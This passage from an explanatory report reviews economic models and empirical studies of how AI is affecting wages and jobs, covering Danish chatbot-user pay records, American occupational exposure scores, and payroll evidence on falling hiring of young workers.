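Carpena and Galle estimate a smaller overall gain in real income, 8.7%. About half of that comes from people working longer hours or finding jobs, and the rest from higher hourly pay. Real pay rises in every occupation, but least for scientific technicians and administrative staff, whose work is highly exposed to AI and fairly easy for it to replace. Poorer groups gain more on average, though the relationship is weak. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary from the institute that published the paper, puts the gain for people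 who didn't finish high school at about 9.3%. According to the summary, Carpena and Galle based the size of the gains on experiments with management consultants, scaled by each occupation's exposure. They call their assumptions strong, which seems fair.

*Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents two models in which AI helps people work but does not automate any tasks. In the first, workers need special expertise to use AI. When more people have that expertise, productivity rises more and AI widens pay gaps less. In the second, AI changes which tasks people can do. Productivity depends heavily on the tasks that few people can do, while inequality depends on how many workers crowd into the same few tasks.

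Suppose a clinic has ten people who can take blood samples and one who can interpret the results. A tool that lets two of the ten interpret results removes a bottleneck and leaves fewer people competing to take samples. A tool that lets more people take samples would increase that competition and hardly raise the clinic's output. Productivity and inequality therefore need not rise or fall together.

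### Why the models disagree

| Model | Overall gain | Pay gaps | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althoff and Reichardt | Average pay +28%, or +0.3% with adoption costs | Narrower | AI makes skilled work easier, and its other gains are spread fairly evenly |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Working time per unit of output −17% in the average occupation | Wider between occupations | Productivity gains are larger in expert jobs |
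| Carpena and Galle | Real income +8.7% | Slightly narrower | AI replaces mainly office work, and people can change occupation |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Theory only | Wider or narrower | Who can use AI, and which tasks it opens up |

Althoff and Reichardt disagree with Hosseini and Lichtinger mainly about whether AI raises productivity more in well-paid jobs. Neither pair has strong evidence, because both rely largely on ratings of what AI could do to each task, many of them made by language models, rather than on measured gains. They also measure different things, since Hosseini and Lichtinger leave out pay gaps within occupations, where most experiments found that AI helped weaker workers catch up. As in the earlier example of the two analysts and the cleaner, AI could narrow gaps within occupations and widen them between occupations, in which case both papers would be partly right.

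The models also give conflicting results about skills. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) project that social skills will become more valuable and analytical skills less so. Althoff and Reichardt find that mathematical skills keep much of their value while verbal and social skills lose more. Given this conflict, neither result is a sound basis for choosing a degree.

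The first three models in the table all assume a perfectly competitive labour market, in which no employer can pay a worker less than she adds to revenue. That removes bargaining power, one of the main reasons why pass-through might be low. Althoff and Reichardt also leave out unemployment and income from capital. Hosseini and Lichtinger leave out the possibility that firms use AI instead of workers, because plausible assumptions about this substitution could make inequality rise a lot or fall. The models are therefore more useful for judging which workers might gain relative to others than how much of AI's gains workers as a whole will receive.

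### Newcomers and people already in the job

When AI makes a job easier to enter, the gains often go to newcomers rather than to the people already doing it. Suppose 100 people earn $40 an hour in an occupation. AI lets 50 more people join them from jobs that paid $20, and the competition lowers pay to $36.

| Group | People | Pay before | Pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in the job | 100 | $40 | $36 | −10% |
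| Newcomers | 50 | $20 | $36 | +80% |
| Everyone | 150 | $33.33 | $36 | +8% |

Average pay rises by 8%, although two thirds of the people have taken a pay cut. Pay statistics for the occupation would show a fall of 10%, because they don't include what the newcomers used to earn.

Taxi driving may be a real example. Thompson told MIT Sloan that knowing the local streets used to be "a real differentiator" for drivers, and satellite navigation has since made that knowledge much less valuable. MIT lecture slides (2026) show that the number of American taxi drivers rose by 209% between 2000 and 2018. Ride-hailing apps also brought in customers and drivers, so navigation was not the only cause of the increase.

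In Autor and Thompson's model, automation always raises total output but always leaves somebody worse off. In Althoff and Reichardt's middle scenario, by contrast, everyone already at work gains, most by the equivalent of a permanent pay rise of 15% to 45%, because AI speeds up so much work that the gain outweighs the extra competition. Without that speed-up, a small group of workers loses. Gains also vary most among older workers, who have less time to make up for what they lose by changing occupation. But all these results assume free adoption and no unemployment, so they probably understate how many people would lose.

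Freund and Mann explain that when AI takes over one task, the others become a larger part of the job. If AI takes over data analysis, an analyst who is good with clients may gain, while a colleague hired for her data skills may lose. They project that moderate exposure to AI will help workers on average and high exposure will harm them, with wide differences between people in the same occupation.

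People already in a job can sometimes keep newcomers out. If AI becomes able to diagnose complex conditions, nurse practitioners could take on work that doctors do now. Autor and Thompson expect this to raise nurse practitioners' pay and lower doctors' pay, but only if the rules on who may diagnose patients change, which they expect doctors' organisations to resist. If the rules stay as they are, doctors could use AI to see more patients without facing new competition, while nurse practitioners would gain little.

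## What has happened to pay in jobs that use AI

Pay records are better evidence than any model of how AI has affected pay so far, and the most detailed study of them comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces on whether they used AI chatbots, then linked the answers to official records of each worker's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to average pay.

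### Danish workers two years after ChatGPT

The late-2024 survey covered 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time: teachers, journalists, software developers, lawyers and other legal staff, accountants, financial advisers, office clerks, and workers in marketing, human resources, customer support and IT support. About 43% of employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and 6% prohibited it. Where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied one and offered training, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Where the employer did none of this, 7% used them daily.

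Chatbot users earned more than similar workers in the same occupation who didn't use chatbots and whose employers didn't encourage their use. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4% for users whose employers didn't. But both gaps were just as large before ChatGPT existed, so a survey that only compared pay in 2024 would have wrongly attributed them to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing how each group's earnings changed after November 2022. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the results rule out an average effect of more than 2% on either.

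They also found no detectable effect on the earnings of daily users, people who had started in the first year, or those who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Rigid pay rules don't seem to explain the lack of a detectable effect. Central union agreements set teachers' pay, while software developers and marketing staff have more room to negotiate, but the results for these groups did not differ systematically.

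The strength of this evidence on pass-through depends on how much time people really saved. If a worker's productivity rises by 3% and half of the gain reaches her pay, she earns 1.5% more, which is too little for the study to distinguish from zero. Someone who saves an hour of an eight-hour day and fills it with equally useful work produces about 14% more per hour, and the same pass-through would raise her pay by about 7%. The lack of a visible pay gain among people who reported such large savings is therefore better evidence of low pass-through, unless they overestimated the savings. The 2025 version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, estimated that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay.

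Among Danish users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks, so they don't seem to have spent it resting, as Suh and Oh concluded Korean workers did. Some of the other tasks may have been worth little to employers because AI created them. Many teachers, for example, now spend time trying to detect homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot at work still had extra work because of chatbots.

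### What an average of zero can hide

The 2% limit applies only to the average. Even among similar workers, earnings changes over the period varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. Some users could therefore have gained a lot from AI and others lost a lot without changing the average.

Humlum and Vestergaard checked this by asking people directly, and 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This makes large, offsetting gains and losses unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about small ones, because people can't be sure whether they would have got a raise without chatbots. The survey also included only people who worked in one of the 11 occupations in mid-2024, so it missed anyone who had already lost such a job and not found another.

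The official records partly fill this gap because they track everyone who worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT, including those who later left. These people's hours changed no differently whether or not their original workplace encouraged chatbots. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also didn't cut junior staff more than other workplaces did. The results rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in the share of early-career workers.

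All these comparisons would miss an effect that AI had on everyone in an occupation. If chatbots let newcomers in and lowered pay equally for users and non-users, the difference between them would still be zero. A large effect of this kind looks unlikely, because the 11 occupations together kept a steady 20% share of all Danish earnings. But the records end in December 2024, when AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, were still rare.

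In the official records, however, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT's release, especially into IT support. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and about 3 of those points came from moving into occupations that generally pay more.

The 12 points are not good evidence of a gain from AI, because people often change occupation for better pay and most of the comparison group had not changed occupation. Comparing these users with people who switched without using chatbots would be more informative. Switching could also lead to chatbot use, as Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge, because people in an unfamiliar job have more reason to ask for help. In any case, too few users switched to raise users' average pay.

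### How researchers score exposure

Few countries can link surveys to pay records like this. Most studies of AI and pay instead score each occupation's exposure to AI and check whether pay has grown more slowly in high-scoring occupations, so the result depends on how the researchers built the score.

The AI Occupational Exposure index, which Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021, links 52 human abilities to ten uses of AI, such as image generation. An occupation scores high if it needs abilities that AI also has. Tyna Eloundou and her co-authors instead assessed whether a language model could substantially cut the time each task takes at the same quality. Both scores estimate what AI could do. Anthropic's score also draws on records of what people do with its chatbot, Claude. It is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, for which people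 have been using Claude.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared several scores. The two estimates of what AI could do agree fairly well (a correlation of 0.85), but Anthropic's score correlates less closely with the others (about 0.55 to 0.65). It also fits poorly with what workers report. Bick and colleagues found that 80% of chief executives and 8% of receptionists used generative AI at work, but Anthropic's score is 0.03 for chief executives and 0.43 for receptionists.

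Claude's users are not a cross-section of the workforce. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American jobs, but work of that kind accounts for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of jobs and 0.7% of conversations. A score built from these conversations therefore reflects both how useful AI is in an occupation and how many people in that occupation use Claude.

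Yin and Ogut tested how much the choice of score affects the results. They ran the same difference-in-differences analysis on 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024 with each of ten scores. The scores were built from conversations with AI products, including Claude at different dates, the version of Claude for businesses, and Microsoft Copilot. The largest estimated effect on weekly wages was 3.7 times the smallest, and the largest estimated effect on employment was 1.9 times the smallest. Some scores cover fewer occupations than others, which may explain part of the spread. But two researchers studying the same question with the same pay data could still reach quite different answers because they chose different scores.

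The choice also affects which workers count as exposed. One of the scores comes from the same Anthropic research that Edlich and Slok use. When Yin and Ogut adjusted it to reflect the number of workers in each occupation rather than the number of conversations, statistical assistants dropped 340 places, and customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers moved to the top. The adjusted ranking isn't obviously right either, since it seems to favour occupations just for being large. But a study of whether AI harms low-paid workers could easily get a different answer if cashiers moved from the little-exposed group to the highly exposed one.

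### The 6.7% wage gap

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, estimate the largest loss. They matched Anthropic's scores to official pay data for 321 American occupations and compared average real wages in 2023–2025 with those in 2015–2022. They report that wages in highly exposed occupations fell 6.7% behind, with no significant effect on employment. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

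The loss appears to be largest in low-paid work. The table divides occupations into quarters by their average pay before 2023 and gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors.

| Occupations | Effect on real wages | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-paid quarter | −10.7% | −16.8% to −4.6% |
| Second quarter | −5.7% | −14.2% to +2.8% |
| Third quarter | −4.0% | −8.5% to +0.4% |
| Highest-paid quarter | −2.8% | −8.2% to +2.6% |

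Only the first effect is clearly different from zero. That doesn't establish that low-paid occupations did worse than high-paid ones, because the ranges overlap. A difference as large as the one between the top and bottom quarters would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

An investment firm may have a stake in how people see AI, but the paper has more serious weaknesses that any reader can check. One is that it is unclear what the 6.7% measures. Edlich and Slok describe it as the gap between the 11 occupations with a score of at least 0.5 and the other 310. But they also report an estimate for blue-collar jobs, which they could not have calculated this way because none of the 11 is a blue-collar job. The 6.7% is more likely the estimated difference between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1. No occupation scores above 0.75, and the average is 0.17. If so, customer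 service representatives (0.70) would be about 4% behind cashiers (0.08).

The paper's other results support this reading. When Edlich and Slok set the cutoff for "highly exposed" at 0.4, the gap was 1.9%, and when they set it at 0.6, the gap was 1.7% and no longer significant. A gap of 6.7% at a cutoff of 0.5 would be odd.

The analysis also counts every occupation equally, however many people work in it. Between 2022 and 2024, average real pay fell in seven of the 11 highly exposed occupations and rose in four. But almost two thirds of the workers were in the four where it rose, mainly because customer service employs nearly half of them. Weighting the 11 changes by the number of workers turns an average fall of 0.9% into a rise of 0.8%. So the typical worker in this group was in an occupation where average real pay rose.

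Some workers can still have fallen behind others whose pay rose faster. Here are a few of the occupations from the paper's appendix.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Change in average real pay, 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | +3.2% |
| Hosts and hostesses in restaurants | 0.07 | +5.1% |
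| Childcare workers | 0.01 | +4.4% |
| Restaurant cooks | 0.01 | +3.6% |

After the pandemic, American employers struggled to fill low-paid jobs, such as those in restaurants, so they raised pay. AI can do little of this work. Customer service representatives got a smaller raise than cooks, and the method attributes such gaps to AI, although they could have appeared without it. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results. This is a particular problem for the lowest-paid quarter, where few occupations are highly exposed to AI and many of the others had unusually large raises.

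The paper's most striking figure, a 24.3% loss in service occupations, is based on only about 22 occupations, and Edlich and Slok advise caution about it. Their examples of service workers include concierges, with a score of 0.19, and childcare workers, with one close to zero. If the 24.3% is also the difference between scores of 0 and 1, the estimated loss for a concierge is less than 5%.

### Other evidence from American pay

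Davis's February 2026 analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, found no such gap. It plotted wage growth since late 2022 against AI exposure for 205 occupations, and the trend line was almost perfectly flat. Average weekly wages, not adjusted for inflation, rose 7.5% nationwide and 8.5% in the 10% of industries most exposed to AI.

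Exposure may have affected some workers' pay even though the overall line is flat, and Davis found some variation when he took account of how much an occupation rewards experience. In the median occupation, experienced workers earn 40% more than beginners. The difference is under 10% for fast-food cooks and over 100% for lawyers. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with wage growth 0.28 percentage points lower in occupations where experience adds nothing to pay (a little under 1% in total over three years, if that is an annual rate) and about 0.2 points higher where experience adds a lot. Jobs that hardly reward experience tend to pay badly, so this gives some support to the worry about low-paid workers, but the effect is far smaller than the one Edlich and Slok report.

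Average wages can also rise because the mix of workers changes, for instance when firms don't replace juniors who leave. In computer systems design, employment fell by 5% while average pay rose by 16.7%, and some of that rise may come from such a change. But a study of American payrolls that compared workers of different ages found that base pay had hardly adjusted, so the changing mix probably isn't hiding a large fall in pay.

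*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses individual workers' pay rather than occupational averages. It draws on American survey data from 2018 to June 2026 and compares the quarter of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, as ranked by Felten and his co-authors' index, with the quarter in the least exposed. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in the most exposed occupations. Since then, this figure has fallen by about 0.55 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations.

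The effect of experience on pay has also changed. An extra year now adds about 0.26 points more to pay than before for someone three years into a career, and 0.12 points less for someone 25 years in. Levy Yeyati and colleagues suggest that AI makes textbook knowledge less valuable and judgement from practice more valuable, while some older experience goes out of date. They describe the change as favouring less experienced workers, which is true of what each extra year adds but doesn't mean that beginners earn more. If the first years of experience now add more to pay, people who don't have them yet have fallen further behind.

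The table shows what the estimates imply for four workers in exposed occupations. The paper reports the second row, and the others follow from its estimates.

| Years of schooling | Years since leaving education | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | About −6% |
| 16 | 15 | −3% |
| 16 | 30 | About −4% |
| 12 | 15 | About −1% |

New graduates lose the most and people with less schooling lose less, which seems to contradict the finding that low-paid occupations lost most. But these percentages come from comparing jobs such as software developer and lawyer with jobs such as truck driver and waiter, so the raises in low-paid work after the pandemic could explain much of the overall loss here too.

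The finding about schooling is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares people with more and less schooling in the same occupation. But AI may not be the only cause. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also compared the least exposed quarter with the next quarter up, where AI should have had little effect, and found a similar fall in the value of schooling. They note that this fall had begun before ChatGPT, while the fall in highly exposed occupations had not. When exposure is measured with Eloundou and her co-authors' score instead, the value of schooling still falls by 0.42 points, but the rise in the value of early experience is much weaker.

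### Advertised pay since the spread of agents

Chatbots mostly help a worker with her tasks, while agents can complete some tasks without her, so evidence from 2023 and 2024 may be of little use for judging how agents affect pay. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models, agents' share of the text processed grew from 0.3% in January 2025 to 77% in September 2026.

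One study measured each firm's exposure by how closely its share price had moved with growth in the use of AI agents. It then followed job adverts from listed American companies after September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Over the next six months, the number of adverts grew 4.7% less at firms with one standard deviation more exposure. Advertised pay at these firms grew 0.6% more, with a range from 0.7% less to 1.9% more, so there was no sign that they offered lower salaries.

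This result has the same weakness as other averages, because Borri and colleagues took the mean over all adverts that stated a salary. Most of the missing adverts were for jobs below senior level. Suppose a firm used to advertise 100 jobs, half of them junior at $60,000 and half senior at $120,000. If it advertises 5% fewer junior jobs and changes nothing else, average advertised pay rises by about 0.9%, which is more than the 0.6% in the study. A small cut in the salary for each job could therefore have gone unnoticed. Adverts also show only what firms offer new recruits, so the pay of existing staff could have changed differently.

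### Typical workers and low-paid workers

The evidence so far suggests little change in pay for typical workers in exposed jobs. The Danish study is the most convincing because it has data on who used AI and what they earned, and nearly everyone in it reported no effect. The American studies use more recent data but weaker comparisons, and their estimates for a mid-career worker range from no effect to a loss of a few per cent. None of these studies shows a general rise in pay close to the time savings that many users report. A loss of 1% or 2%, which is $600 to $1,200 a year for someone earning $60,000, could still be too small for any of them to detect.

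Much less is known about low-paid workers. Few of the 11 Danish occupations are badly paid, and the American studies seem to disagree, although they could both be right because they compare different people. A call-centre worker without a degree may have lost less than a colleague with one and still have fallen behind a cook. Neither comparison shows that AI was the cause, so the claim that AI has already cut low-paid workers' wages by a tenth is not well supported.

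Customer service is probably the most useful occupation to watch, because it is large, fairly badly paid and highly exposed to AI by Anthropic's measure. According to Edlich and Slok, average real pay in customer service rose by 2.6% between 2022 and 2024, but the number of jobs fell by 5.3%. We can't tell how much of that fall was due to AI. Anyone who lost one of those jobs no longer counts towards the occupation's average pay, even if her earnings have dropped to zero.

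## Losses among young workers who are not hired

An occupation's average pay leaves out people who never got a job in it, as well as those who lost one. Productivity measures also leave these people out because they cover only a firm's employees.

Suppose a firm's five workers produce 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 units an hour, an average of 8. The two who produce least are juniors. Both leave for other jobs, and the firm doesn't replace them. The other three produce no more than before, but mean and median output per worker both rise by 25%, from 8 to 10. Total output has dropped from 40 to 30, but anyone who looks only at output per worker will see a success. The two people who would have filled the vacant jobs lose out, and the firm has no record of them.

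Now suppose the firm buys an AI tool that lets the remaining three workers do the juniors' work as well, which brings total output back to 40. Output per worker is then 13.3, or 67% more than at the start. The three workers' own output has risen by only a third, and the rest of the increase comes from no longer counting the juniors.

### What the payroll records show

Researchers have to count jobs to find such losses. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), updated in August 2026, is the best-known count. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million American workers. The sample covers the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any given month.

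Compared with the American workforce, the sample has too many large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations, and too few shops, restaurants and hotels. Following the same firms leaves out those that closed, so employment in the sample grew faster than in the country as a whole. About 30% of job titles were missing, and the researchers filled in what they could from the same worker's other months.

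They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, using the score by Eloundou and her co-authors.

| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | About +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth | About +4% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | About +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | About −11% |

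The paper's headline figure, a gap of 19%, comes from the last two rows. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in 2022, there would now be 110 if their numbers had grown as fast as those of young workers elsewhere. There are 89, which is 19% fewer than 110. The number of these jobs has therefore fallen by 11%, not 19%, and the rest of the gap is growth that didn't happen.

Employment figures for all ages barely show this loss. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in 2022. The 21 missing jobs per 100 therefore amount to at most 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors report a large shortfall for one small group but no sign of widespread job loss from AI.

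### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

The number of young workers can fall because firms hire fewer of them or because more of them leave. Since 2022, hiring and departures have both slowed at every age in the ADP sample. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so they can't explain the gap. Hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, which can explain it.

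Swedish firms also seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young workers. According to the economics publication ProMarket, the drop in hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds was about four times as large as the change in departures. However, Swedish employment law protects people already in a job, which gave firms an extra reason to adjust through hiring.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), which uses American government records, also points to reduced hiring. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but that rate is hires divided by the number of workers, which had shrunk. A firm that goes from hiring 20 people a year with a staff of 100 to hiring 16 with a staff of 80 still has a hiring rate of 20%.

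Pay data would not show the loss either. In the ADP records, the starting pay of young recruits is not clearly related to AI exposure, so those who still get exposed jobs seem to earn about what they would have earned without AI.

### Uses that replace tasks and uses that help workers

Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand over a whole task, which is automation, or use Claude while doing the task themselves, which is complementary use. For example, telling Claude to write a report is automation, while asking it to check a report you have written is complementary use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment growth across occupations with different levels of each kind of use. The table shows the difference in growth, in percentage points, between occupations with one standard deviation more of each kind and those with less.

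| Age | More automation | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 |

Only the −9.8, −3.6 and +2.4 estimates are statistically significant. Young workers have therefore done worst where people hand tasks over to Claude, while complementary use is associated with slightly faster growth for older workers. More recent Claude records give similar results.

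One possible reason is that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, more easily than it replaces experience. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also suggested this reason for their pay results. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the relationship is no longer significant once the researchers account for the fact that these are also the occupations that employ graduates.

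The split by type of use is probably the paper's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young workers mainly in jobs that people automate with Claude. But the occupations being compared are very different, and work that is easy to hand to software may also be work that firms cut first when they need to save money. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the same split in a government survey and found a difference in the same direction, but the estimate was imprecise and depended on how they handled earlier trends.

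### Junior jobs at firms that adopt AI

An exposure score doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI, so *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compared firms that had adopted generative AI with firms that hadn't. It combined job adverts with the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at 281,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The 10,433 firms that had done so by March 2025 were less than 4% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs.

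Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, junior employment at adopters was about 9% lower than the trend at other firms would imply, while senior employment at adopters kept growing. Comparing juniors with seniors within the same firm also gives a relative fall of about 9%. This comparison helps rule out firm-wide problems such as weak sales, which would usually affect both groups. At adopters, the fall was concentrated in the junior jobs most exposed to AI.

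Slower hiring was the cause here too. Adopters hired about four fewer juniors per quarter, while the number of juniors leaving fell by only one. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a drop in hiring of about 80%, but they appear to have divided by the average for all firms, which is five junior hires per quarter. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and, judging by other figures in the paper, made about 15 junior hires per quarter, so the drop was probably closer to 27%.

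Hosseini and Lichtinger show how these results can be compatible with the experiments in which AI helped less experienced workers most. Suppose a firm's juniors work 100 hours a week in total. AI takes over 20 hours of that work, and juniors do the rest 25% faster, in 64 hours instead of 80. If the firm has no use for extra output, it needs 36% fewer junior hours, even though every junior has become more productive.

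Juniors could use the time AI saves to do work that seniors used to do. To check whether this has happened, Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to identify the tasks in 355,013 job adverts from 1,000 firms. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can speed up became rarer in adverts for juniors but not in adverts for seniors, though the evidence is borderline. Typical senior tasks did not move into junior adverts.

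The content of jobs is changing at other employers too. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, measured the share of work that AI could speed up in 9.4 million American job adverts. This share fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. About half of the remaining drop came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 39% came from changes to the tasks within similar jobs. Firms may also keep juniors for harder work. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), a survey experiment, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the tasks were complex, by about half a point on a five-point scale. However, managers may not hire as they say they would.

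The main weakness of the LinkedIn study is that junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, before most of them had posted their first advert for an AI specialist. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. If so, some of those jobs could come back if AI does less than the firms expected. The evidence is more convincing when the researchers track each firm from the date of its first advert. Junior employment then starts to fall about six months after the advert and is 8% lower after two years.

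Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut junior staff more than other workplaces did, but encouraging chatbot use is a much smaller step than recruiting someone to rebuild the firm's work around AI. American adopters are also unusual because more than half are in information or professional services, which had other problems in 2023.

### Whether AI caused the fall

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that rising interest rates are a more likely cause of the fall in young workers' employment than AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and so has an interest in the answer, but their evidence deserves attention. Job adverts in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, when the US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, and fell for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out that November. Almost half of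 the fall in employment that the 2025 version of the ADP study reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot.

A general hiring freeze can also look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 hires and dismisses nobody for a year, its 22–25 age group shrinks by 25%. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group, and no new 22-year-olds join it. Every older group stays the same size because younger workers move up to replace those who leave. If occupations exposed to AI cut their hiring most, for whatever reason, their youngest group would shrink most.

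A single cut in hiring can widen the employment gap for young workers for four years. Suppose an occupation that used to recruit 100 people aged 22 every year cuts this to 80 and keeps it there. Its 22–25 group falls from 400 to 380 after a year, then to 360, 340 and 320 over the next three. This weakens one of the arguments that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, although interest rates peaked long ago. The recent widening is evidence that hiring hasn't recovered, which counts against an explanation based on interest rates, but it doesn't show that AI is replacing more juniors each year.

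Higher interest rates may hit exposed occupations harder. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to interest rates, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths stayed at about 18 percentage points. They acknowledge that these estimates, which predate 2020 and mostly reflect industries that produce goods, may miss the effect on office work. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025.

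Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have conceded part of the point about timing. Their February 2026 paper, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), compares exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm. In this comparison, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they accept that other causes probably explain at least part of what happened before then. This result has since become less certain. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), their summary of the August update, they say the comparisons within firms now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

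#### Earlier trends and education

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was also falling behind before ChatGPT. During the pandemic it pulled ahead of employment in the least exposed occupations, with the lead peaking at about 13 points in mid-2020. That lead was gone by November 2022, and employment in exposed occupations has since fallen about 17 points behind. A return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, so something else must have kept the decline going. But the decline averaged about five points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't seem to have sped up when AI arrived.

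Controlling for education changes the result the most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, whereas graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. When the ADP researchers allow for the share of graduates, the gap shrinks from 18 points to 9, which is only marginally significant. Which figure is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If the reason is something other than AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the 18-point figure overstates AI's effect. If AI is replacing what graduates learned at university, the 9-point figure leaves out part of AI's effect. The researchers can't tell from the data which explanation is right, so they treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

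#### Government surveys and earlier recessions

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a range from 6 points less to 1 point more. In the ADP data, the gap over the same period was 13 points. The two sources show very similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional services, information and finance. But in education, health care and public administration, young people's employment grew about 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations according to the survey, and 7 points slower according to ADP.

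Changes in how the survey weights its answers explain part of the disagreement. But some young people whom ADP's clients didn't hire may have found similar work at a hospital, school or government office outside the sample. If so, the ADP figures overstate the loss for young people as a whole.

Meng and Chen find that, in government employment records up to the end of 2025, young workers in exposed industries fell about 16% behind, after allowing for how young workers did in other industries and how older workers did in both. For the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, the same method gives falls of 15% to 18%, which generative AI can't have caused. But older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, and this time they seem not to have. A fall of this size can therefore happen without AI, but AI may still have contributed this time.

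#### Two reviews of the evidence

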